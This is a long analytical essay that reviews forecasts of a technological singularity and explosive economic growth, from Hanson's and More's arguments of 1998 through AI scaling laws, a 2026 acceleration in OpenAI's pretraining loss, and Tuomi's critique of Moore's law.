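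In the mid-2020s world output has grown by roughly 3% a year and population by a little under 1%, which gives a ratio of about 59% under the same formula. The ratio would have reached 74% if the trend had continued. It fell instead, mostly because population growth, which Hanson held constant, has slowed. After 30 years the economy is therefore further from his threshold than it was in 1995, and the trend no longer supports the date of 2150.

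### More's Surge

In his comment for the 1998 symposium, More reached a similar conclusion by thinking about organisations. He granted that a superintelligence might appear suddenly, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with gradual effects on the world.

More argued that a superintelligence could not change the world alone. It would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, corporations and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came first, physical changes would take time. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had visibly improved only in the previous few years, as companies redesigned their procedures around them.

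Max More thought the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people, and that a few would hardly affect overall growth. This is the weaker part of his case, because a company with one such program can run as many copies as it has computers for. His point about cooperation is stronger, but it assumes that slow organisations continue to dominate the economy. New firms staffed mainly by machines could avoid much of the delay inside old ones, though they would still need building permits, electricity and customers. He also gave no growth rate for his Surge, so nearly any acceleration short of Vinge's would fit it.

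Hanson argued in his own symposium comment that if thinking becomes cheaper once, output jumps once, and growth need not be any faster afterwards. A country whose output doubles because of a new technology and then grows at 3% again is richer, but it isn't growing explosively. The distinction between a one-time jump and faster growth matters less if the jump is very large and takes only a few years.

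### Hanson's history of growth modes

Meanwhile, Hanson was developing an argument for the opposite conclusion. In the month his model appeared, he wrote on a mailing list that economic history looked like a sequence of steady exponential modes, each much faster than the last (Hanson, 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*). He suggested that a new mode might begin within about 50 years, with the economy doubling in anywhere from a month to four years. In March 2000, he wrote that he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century (Hanson, 2000, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*).

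Hanson gave the full argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised substantially in 2000. He took estimates of world output from the economic historian Brad De Long, replaced the oldest ones with newer population estimates, and fitted curves to 54 data points covering two million years. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he was the first to examine economic output rather than population over such a long period. For most of that period, though, the output figures are calculated from population, on the assumption that most people lived near subsistence.

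| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The doubling time of 6.3 years is for a mode that had not fully arrived. Output in Hanson's own time doubled more slowly, about every 15 years, and he explained this as the middle of a long transition. In his table, farming grows about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. Hunting, in turn, grew about 150 times as fast as animal brains had earlier. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

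That range looks precise only because three past speed-ups happened to be similar. Hanson also fitted the data with a simple sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred model. The sum suggests a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The two models fit the data almost equally well, but their estimates of the next doubling time differ by a factor of up to about 160.

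The dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted through as much growth as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson tested his preferred model on data up to 1900 and found that it would have predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while actual growth was 37-fold. The sum of exponentials came much closer, at 35-fold. He concluded that such models predict growth rates more reliably than timing. In a later version, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

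Hanson's preferred model can now be tested on growth rates too. The fitted formula implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, when the industrial mode was due to overtake the old economy, rising slowly afterwards. At 5.5%, output would double in about 13 years. Actual growth has been nearer 3%, which doubles output in about 23 years. The industrial mode has not moved towards the six-year doubling time he used to calculate the speed of the next mode.

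### A technology that might meet the condition

The history of modes did not explain why an economy should suddenly speed up. Hanson proposed an explanation in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum. He still held that improving one small sector could not transform growth. Even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of US output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and labour is an input to almost everything. A machine that could replace people at most tasks would therefore improve nearly every project in the line, including the worst.

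Hanson gave three reasons to expect much faster growth from such machines. Factories can turn out machine workers far faster than parents and schools can raise human ones. Computing costs fall faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a machine worker would fall just as fast. And a faster-growing economy would buy more computers, which would make computers improve faster. None of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people, so the growth could happen even if he was right to doubt an intelligence explosion. He thought such machines would most likely come from scanning a human brain in detail and running a copy on a computer.

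Hanson predicted that if the next speed-up matched past ones, which he put at 60-fold to 250-fold, the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". That range doesn't fit the 15-year doubling time he gave in the same article. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. His range does fit the 6.3-year doubling time in his earlier paper, but growth since then has not matched that figure.

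The equations of June 1998 and the history of modes differ most over how quickly growth speeds up, which takes a century and a half in the equations but only a few years in the history. They also have different weaknesses. The equations identify a cause but leave the technology unspecified, while the history is extrapolated from a handful of events whose causes are unknown. Machine labour connects the two, but it would have to be extremely productive. By the 1998 formulas, an economy that doubles every month needs even its worst project to return almost 1,700% a year, so each investment would have to repay its full cost in about three weeks.

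### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate change, asked whether such an acceleration had begun. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he worked out what the data should look like if it had. He published a revised version in 2021.

His model depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines and software, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 1.25% more machines per worker when the price of machines falls by 1% relative to wages. They therefore spend more on machines as machines get cheaper, and capital takes a growing share of income. Nordhaus assumed this value, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Eventually output depends almost wholly on capital, and because all capital keeps improving, the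 growth rate rises even though innovation never speeds up. At an elasticity below 1, this acceleration doesn't happen, because capital takes a shrinking share of income as machines get cheaper, and scarce labour holds back growth.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson reported that Nordhaus had derived six predictions about the direction of economic trends and that the data contradicted four of them. The two that held suggested that growth above 20% a year was at least a century away, and the best estimates put the elasticity below 1. According to a forum summary of the 2021 version of Nordhaus's paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one failed prediction was that productivity growth would be accelerating, when it was in fact slowing. Hanson accepted that the model had failed but recommended it as a standard for future work because its predictions were specific enough to be proved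 wrong.

Nordhaus's tests are good evidence against a gradual acceleration already under way, which is the kind Hanson's equations describe, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one. In his paper on growth modes, Hanson imagined a transition that becomes noticeable in 2041. In 2040 it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value, so 3% growth becomes at most 3.012%. No statistician could detect that change, and Nordhaus's tests would miss it too. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

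The elasticity may also change as machines improve. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines get better at tasks as they accumulate data. Labour and capital are complements at any given moment, but capital can eventually take over the tasks, and output can become infinite in finite time. Data or capital alone would bring only finite growth, but each helps the other grow. In this model, an elasticity below 1 today doesn't rule out runaway growth later.

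### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) is the fullest review of the arguments. It was written by Erdil and Besiroglu, who were both at Epoch AI at the time. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%, and asked how likely this would be if AI could do nearly all human work.

Their central point resembles one Hanson made in 2008. Investors can increase the total supply of machines but not of labour, the most important input to production. AI workers would remove that limit. More output would then pay for more AI workers and more research, which would raise output again.

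A second argument does not depend on technical progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on a middling estimate of how much computing a human brain does. In their model, growth then exceeds 30% a year if the economy invests at least 20% of its output, which many countries already do. If the brain does ten times as much computing, each worker costs $150,000, and by the same formula the economy would have to invest everything it produces to grow that fast.

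Their third argument is about bottlenecks. Suppose AI makes the output of most tasks practically unlimited, but people must still do a tenth of them. With an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks, total output rises a hundredfold. Everyone moves to that tenth, which multiplies the work done on it by ten, and the abundance of everything else makes that work ten times as valuable. If people must do a quarter of the tasks and the elasticity is one third, output rises only eightfold.

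Hanson's bottlenecks therefore limit how far output can rise, but the limit may be very high. Whether growth is explosive then depends on how long the rise takes. At 30% a year, output grows a hundredfold in about 18 years and eightfold in about 8. If either increase took 50 years, average growth would be too slow to count as explosive. "Practically unlimited" is also a generous assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware of 2023 could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the US workforce.

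Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation and a preference for human service. They judged five unlikely and four very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but thought explosive growth only about as likely as not. These judgments can be consistent because several small chances of failure can combine into a large one. If each of five objections had a 10% chance of being decisive, each of the other four had a 2% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none was decisive would be about 54%. Erdil and Besiroglu warned, however, that the objections are correlated and that their models extend far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

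### What has reached the economy by 2026

The world economy grows about 3% a year, a tenth of the rate Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, and any effect of AI on that growth is hard to isolate. The forecasts in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) required estimates of how AI affects productivity growth and capital's share of income, but the paper found that direct estimates remain scarce.

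Scientific research is a good place to look for Hanson's bottlenecks, because AI has already made some parts of it much easier. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify what AI produces. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

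This is the pattern Hanson described in 1998, and it also supports More's point about the physical world. The gain is modest, since saving seven hours of a 45-hour week leaves time for about 18% more of the same work. The figures are scientists' own impressions, and many of the study's authors work for Google, which sells the tools, though a growing backlog does not make the tools look good. OpenAI's users show a similar imbalance. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

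Testing is slow partly because it costs money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as still expensive and time-consuming. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders. Robots might eventually do much of this work and remove the bottleneck, but that would require building laboratories as well as writing better software.

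Ordinary growth figures can't show whether a sudden acceleration is close. Suppose an industry makes up 0.1% of world output and doubles every year while everything else grows at 3%. In its first year it adds a tenth of a percentage point to growth, which is easy to miss. Seven years later it is nearly a tenth of the economy, and its next doubling adds about nine points. Hanson observed that industries growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down as the economy's size begins to limit them, and only very rarely raise the whole economy's growth to their own rate. AI may be approaching this limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that algorithmic progress has depended on ever more computing power, and that power supply, capital or the growth of the wider economy may constrain how much more computing power companies can add.

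## Lanier, McDermott and the gap between hardware and software

Vinge's 1993 forecast relied mostly on the trend in computer hardware and gave no separate date for the software that a machine worker would also need. Several critics thought the forecast would fail on the software. They were willing to assume that computers would keep getting faster, but they doubted that faster computers would be smarter.

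Alexander Chislenko, a commentator at the 1998 symposium, gave the shortest version of this doubt. He argued that if programmers can model the mind of a small insect today, a million times the memory and speed in forty years will let them model a great many very fast insects. To model more advanced minds, they would need better design methods, which would have to come from slow human designers or some automatic kind of evolution. Chislenko saw promise in genetic algorithms, which breed programs through random variation and selection. But he expected them to be of limited use where each trial takes a long time, as with a spaceship's controls, or where a failure could kill people, as in a nuclear power plant.

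The argument assumes that the program stays the same while the computer grows. This is true of a finished program such as a spreadsheet, which does the same things on a computer a million times faster. But it may not be true of a program that learns, because a bigger network with more examples might learn to do things that a smaller one never could. At the same symposium, Bostrom expected that with adequate hardware, methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms would succeed fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. He offered this as an intuition, without evidence, and said there was no way to be sure. If the software proved very hard, he thought people might copy human brains into computers instead, and if they couldn't do that either, the singularity would be delayed.

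### Lanier on real computers

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made the fullest case that software would hold computers back. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including the belief that Moore's law would improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size. Lanier accepted the hardware trend, and thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he considered it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers hardly got better at writing software as computers got faster. He acknowledged that speech recognition and translation had improved, and that people had learned to run larger databases and networks.

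Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so he could search them. Around 1990 this took about an hour. By 2000 he had a much faster laptop with a much larger disk, and the program had to run overnight.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. If a program compares every file with every other, twice as many files mean four times the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only a thousand times as many files in the same time. If a program has to try every combination of its items, each extra item doubles the work, so a million-fold speed-up allows only about 20 more items. Problems also arise when parts of a computer improve at different rates. If a disk holds a hundred times as much as before but the computer reads it only ten times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long. Lanier wrote that the size of hard disks had outgrown the speed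 of the connections to them.

Lanier put much of the blame on what he called brittleness. Software breaks before it bends, because it "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". As a program grows, it accumulates old code, and programmers spend more of their time reconciling pieces that other people wrote for other purposes. Faster chips make this worse, because companies rush out new versions to exploit them, leaving programmers no time to make the next programmer's job easier.

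Lanier used this to argue against the singularity. Runaway self-improvement needs a first program that can design its own successors, and people had shown no sign of being able to write one. Believers therefore hoped that software would evolve by itself, but more than a decade of research had produced only isolated successes and no general improvement in software. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he also denied that such fundamental achievements were inexorably speeding up.

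Lanier left open whether the trouble with software came from human error or from the nature of software itself. To illustrate the second possibility, he compared software to biology, where parts that change fast can't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He thought it was similarly a mistake to expect that someone could run a neural network on the Linux operating system and wait for Moore's law to make the network big enough to have an insight and rewrite Linux.

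This passage has aged badly. Today's language models are neural networks that companies train mostly on Linux machines. The networks have gone from reading handwritten digits to proving theorems, while Linux has changed far less. Networks now write a great deal of software, though none has rewritten Linux in a flash of insight. Lanier could reply that this progress took the unforeseen achievements he had asked for. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind current language models, probably qualifies as one. But that reply makes his claim very hard to refute, because he could explain any success the same way.

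Lanier's account of ordinary software has held up better. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Lanier also forecast that if Moore's law held for another twenty or thirty years and software stayed mediocre, maintaining computers would occupy almost everyone alive, on "a planet of helpdesks". Twenty-six years later, computing employs a small minority of workers, and AI systems have started to take over writing and repairing code.

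### Kurzweil's reply and McDermott's missing step

Kurzweil answered Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and argued that software was improving too. In 1985, a speech recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000, needed three hours of training, could not follow continuous speech and made many mistakes. By the time of his reply, a far better program cost $50. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from software, because the later program also ran on a much faster computer.

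Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software doubled about every six years and the power of hardware about every year. At those rates, software becomes 32 times as productive over 30 years and hardware about a billion times as powerful. His own figures therefore support most of what Lanier said about the difference in pace. Kurzweil allowed for the delay in his dates, telling Edge's readers that $1,000 would buy enough computing to emulate a human brain by 2020 and that the software would take until around 2030.

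Kurzweil complained that Lanier had ignored his main idea about where AI software would come from. He expected researchers to scan the brain in growing detail, work out its methods and program them into computers. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, examined this reasoning in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), a response to *The Singularity Is Near*. McDermott objected to the step from brain-scale computing to a working theory of intelligence.

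Kurzweil's argument requires computers to match the brain's processing power, scanners to record its structure in enough detail, and researchers to work out from those recordings how thinking works. Forecasters can at least try to extrapolate improvements in chips and scanners, but they cannot use those trends to predict when researchers will discover how thinking works. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 nerve cells in 1986, and twenty years later nobody could derive the worm's behaviour from the diagram.

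Researchers might copy a whole brain and run it without understanding it. But that would give them a human mind on a fast computer, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity. To build a better mind, they would still need to know what to change, or have an efficient way to find out by trial and error.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in the same journal with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He was more interested in self-modifying programs that would learn language in virtual worlds, an approach that needed no brain scans.

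Engineers built the strongest AI systems by running a general learning procedure on enormous amounts of text with enormous computing power, not by scanning a brain. These systems have abilities that nobody programmed and nobody can yet fully explain. McDermott was right that Kurzweil had not shown how to get from hardware to a theory of intelligence. Researchers still lack such a theory, but they were able to build these systems without one.

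Bostrom's forecast was the closest of these on method, at least on neural networks, though genetic algorithms have contributed much less. His timing is harder to judge because "adequate hardware" depends on how much computing a brain does, and the estimates Vinge heard from experts in 1992 differed by a factor of ten million.

### Vinge's own version of the objection

Vinge stated the case against his own view more precisely than his critics did. According to his Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Lanier had argued that software fails to keep up with hardware, while Vinge allowed that it could keep improving and specified how slowly. Such a law could arise with a program that tries every combination of a set of items, since each doubling of the computer's speed lets it handle only one more item.

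Vinge imagined a future without a singularity in which the Year 2000 bug was only the first famous case of large distributed systems being "nibbled to death by rats", and every later attempt at something bigger also failed. He didn't think such failures would make a good warning sign, because some would happen even on the way to a singularity. He preferred to watch for a shift from deterministic engineering to non-deterministic, biological methods. If it came, he thought, the most powerful systems might be best compared to animals within ten or fifteen years, between 2008 and 2013. He expected people to accept some animal unpredictability in a large and complex enough system, even where lives were at stake.

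Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, clearly passes this test. Programmers choose a network's shape and training goal, but the training process sets its billions of numbers. The finished model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers find out what it can do by experimenting on it, much as they would with an animal. Passengers also trust their lives to such networks in driverless taxis.

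Vinge's prediction was somewhat early. AlexNet, a neural network, won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, but the world's most powerful computer systems were still conventionally engineered in 2013. He also called the idea unusually errant speculation. The test concerns only how people build software, not how fast it improves, so a trained network could closely resemble a biological system and still improve logarithmically.

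### Scaling laws and the logarithm

Comparing the Counterpoint with real systems requires a measure of software's "effectiveness", and researchers now have a partial one for language models. In a stage called pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in four each time, its *perplexity* is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The model's *loss* is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, about 1.39 here, and a lower loss means better prediction. Loss on a fixed text involves no human judge, so it avoids an objection that Lanier made to Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person. Lanier pointed out that a computer could also pass because the judge had become less discerning.

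In 2020 a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell along smooth curves. The podcast CoRecursive shows their plots, in which loss follows a power law in computing, in the amount of data and in the number of adjustable parameters. Such regularities are called scaling laws. For computing, with the other quantities well chosen, the law was roughly

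loss = k · C^(−0.05)

where C is the computing used in training and k is a constant. Ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 11%. To halve the loss takes 2^20 times the computing, or about a million times. The table sets this beside the Counterpoint, with loss starting at 1.

| Computing | Effectiveness under Vinge's logarithm | Loss under the scaling law | Fall in loss since the previous row |
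|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 million | 6 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The scaling law matches Vinge's logarithm if effectiveness means the number of times the loss has halved. If effectiveness means the absolute fall in loss, returns diminish faster than Vinge's logarithm implies, because each thousand-fold increase in computing reduces the loss by less than the one before.

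But a small fall in loss can make a system much more useful. Suppose a program must take a thousand steps without a mistake. At an error rate of 0.2% per step it finishes about 14% of the time, at 0.1% about 37%, and at 0.05% about 61%. Error rates on real tasks don't follow directly from loss, but one wrong step can similarly ruin a mathematical proof or a long piece of code. A system whose loss improves slowly can therefore go from useless to reliable on a given task over a fairly short stretch of the loss curve.

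Companies also beat the slow schedule Vinge had in mind by buying more chips as well as better ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At a fourfold rate, a million-fold increase takes ten years, rather than the forty Chislenko had allowed. Spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, so buying more chips can offset the logarithm only temporarily.

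The most important difference is that the Counterpoint concerns the best possible software for a given computer, while a scaling law describes one method of training. If someone finds a better method, the same computer produces a better model. A scaling law cannot confirm Vinge's principle, because it does not measure how far present methods are from the best.

### Better algorithms on the same computers

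AI software has become more efficient as chips have improved, contrary to Lanier's "reverse Moore's law", which held that software got slower and more bloated. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found in 2020 that engineers could match AlexNet with 44 times less computing than it had needed in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. They estimated that Moore's law would have cut the cost of computing only elevenfold over the same period. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

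In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT questioned what such figures mean. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, and added estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested. Together, the improvements accounted for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, whereas earlier work implied a gain of about 22,000-fold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

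A small difference between two scaling laws can make a new method's savings grow with scale. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well at some small scale, and that beyond it loss falls with an exponent of 0.05 for the old method and 0.06 for the new. To match the new method at C times the starting scale, the old one needs C^1.2 times that scale, so the new method saves a factor of C^0.2. The saving is a factor of ten at 100,000 times the starting scale and a factor of a hundred at ten billion times.

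If Gundlach and colleagues are right, hardware and software are less separate than Lanier and Kurzweil both assumed, because the same algorithm yields a larger gain on a bigger computer. Part of what looks like faster progress in software would then come from growth in hardware, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers should expect smaller gains from new algorithms than the historical averages suggest.

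Small models have also improved quickly. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small version of the language model GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the shortest time. By late 2025 they had cut the time on the same eight chips from 45 minutes to under three. The records came in uneven bursts, and some of the gain came from making the program run more efficiently on the chips rather than from better learning. But the example shows that some large improvements don't require scale.

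### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reasons in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki wanted perplexity to become a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards, and he thought this urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

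*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. On the fitted lines, loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it.

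Many people had suspected that gains from pretraining were levelling off. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that they were not. The figures are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the Counterpoint. If computing grows at a steady rate, the scaling law predicts slightly smaller falls in loss each year, not falls seven times as large.

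The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and began to use computing power it had been unable to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of that time, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming together. Although gw doesn't claim to be certain, gw treats this as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

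The scaling law gives a rough way to check this. Effective computing is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For small changes in loss, a fall seven times as steep requires the logarithm of effective computing to grow seven times as fast. If effective computing had only been doubling each year during the bad period, it would have to grow 2^7, or 128-fold, a year. Over nine months that is a factor of about 38, which a company could plausibly reach with a much larger training run and a backlog of better methods. If it had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow ten million-fold a year, which is not feasible. So either the earlier years were unusually slow, as gw believes, or OpenAI found a method that follows a steeper scaling law. A loss curve plotted against dates can't be used to tell which, because it doesn't separate algorithms from computing.

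The sample may also exaggerate the change. It consists of code, so if a company trained its models on more code, the loss would fall faster on the sample than on general text. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could arrive as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

The break in OpenAI's losses does not appear in other measures of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output. If so, a model could become much better at prediction without its answers improving as much.

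Loss can also understate a model's capability. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high despite its capability. Pachocki acknowledged that loss has an unknown floor, since some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle. As models approach that floor, the loss curve must flatten, even if they keep gaining other abilities.

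Models learn much of what they know after pretraining, in a second stage of training that uses reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time, but stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. It can therefore miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, as Lorica notes, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

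## Tuomi's challenge to Moore's law

Lanier and McDermott doubted that faster hardware would bring intelligence, but they accepted that hardware would keep getting faster. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher then visiting the European Commission's research centre in Seville, questioned the hardware trend itself. His 2002 paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* argued that no end to the law was in sight because it had never accurately described the industry.

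His complaint matters for singularity forecasts because a modest error in the doubling time becomes enormous over a few decades.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 30 years | Growth in 30 years | Wait for a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 20 | about 1 million | 30 years |
| 2 years | 15 | about 33,000 | 40 years |
| 3 years | 10 | about 1,000 | 60 years |

In *The Pessimist*, the economist Arnold Kling read Tuomi's data as suggesting a doubling time of perhaps three years and noted how much this would change long-range predictions such as Kurzweil's. Starting from 2002, a million-fold improvement would take until 2032 at the rate in the first line of the table and until 2062 at the rate in the last.

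### How one forecast became several

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild, made a forecast about manufacturing costs. A chip with few components spreads its fixed cost over too few of them, while a chip with too many is usually defective, so at any time some number in between gives the lowest cost per component. Moore wrote that this number had doubled about every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

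According to Tuomi, when Moore reviewed the forecast in 1975, he switched to counting components on the most complex chips, whether or not they were the cheapest to make. His newest example was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits, but his calculation treated it as having about 64,000 components. Larger chips accounted for a 20-fold increase since 1959 and finer features for a 32-fold increase, or 640-fold combined. Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Intel stopped making the memory chip within months. Moore also forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years.

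Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, told a conference of chip engineers that he had only ever given doubling times of one year and two years, and that a colleague at Intel had arrived at the famous figure of 18 months by translating the law into processor performance. Yet in April 2002 Intel's website had attributed the 18 months to Moore's 1965 article. By then politicians and economists were also applying the law to the power of whole computers and to the price of computing.

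Tuomi charged that people had kept reinterpreting Moore's law and selecting evidence for it so that it always seemed to have held. This is only partly fair to Moore. He announced the slower doubling as a forecast, and he got its timing wrong. He expected yearly doubling to last another five years, but it ended almost at once. Someone adjusting a law to fit events would not have made that mistake. The charge applies better to later writers, who treated component counts as evidence about speed or price.

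People who drew the graphs also had a lot of freedom in choosing a year for each chip. The 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but Tuomi thought it could equally be placed in 1983, based on the number shipped. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and such a line is much easier to find if each point can move sideways by up to seven years.

### Transistors and speed

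Tuomi then tested each version of the law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced nearly 1.5 billion by then, while doubling every two years would have produced 52 million, which is fairly close to the actual count.

Progress in between was irregular. Tuomi fitted separate trends to three periods and found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared in the mid-1980s, and every 54 months for the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The apparent steady slowdown is misleading because trends fitted inside each period leave out the jumps between them, and the last trend also leaves out the large amounts of memory that Intel was starting to put on the processor chip. Applied one after another,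 the three rates give only about 9 million transistors by 2000, less than a quarter of the real number.

Extra memory raised the transistor count of the 300 MHz Celeron processor from 7.5 million to 19 million within a few months in 1998. Tuomi remarked, with some justice, that Intel seemed to be back in the memory business, since adding memory is not the same as making a processor more powerful. But over the whole 29 years, his figures give a doubling time of just under 25 months, almost exactly what Moore forecast in 1975.

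Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, grew more slowly at first. In desktop computers sold in the US, it rose about fourfold in the first decade, doubling every five years, and somewhat less than tenfold between 1986 and 1995. It grew much faster from about 1994. But clock speed is a poor guide to useful work. The processor in the original IBM PC needed an average of 12 cycles per instruction, while processors in 2002 could carry out three or more instructions per cycle.

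Counting instructions per second allows for that improvement. By this measure, Tuomi found that the performance of Intel's processors took a little over three years to double during the first decade and grew at about the same rate in the second, with no increase for three and a half years from 1982. In his 2003 speech, however, Moore said performance had risen by five or six powers of ten since 1971, a doubling about every 20 months. Tuomi's series stopped in 1995, before some of the fastest growth. The two may also have measured different things, since an instruction that adds two 4-bit numbers does much less than one that adds two 32-bit numbers.

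Tuomi concluded that without a well-defined measure of computing power nobody could show that it had grown exponentially. This goes too far, because even a bad measure gives a usable growth rate over a long enough period. If computing power truly rose by 5.5 powers of ten between 1971 and 2003, it doubled every 21 months. A measure that got the total rise wrong by a factor of ten in either direction would still give a doubling time between 18 and 26 months.

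### The price of computing

Price matters most to a forecaster, because cheaper computing lets a laboratory buy more of it. Sticker prices don't track the cost of computing, because computers also improve. The median US desktop computer roughly doubled in price between 1976 and 1990, and by 1999 it was back near its 1978 price, though it could do far more. Economists therefore adjust for quality with a *hedonic* index. They use price differences between computers on sale to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed, then calculate what a computer of constant quality would cost.

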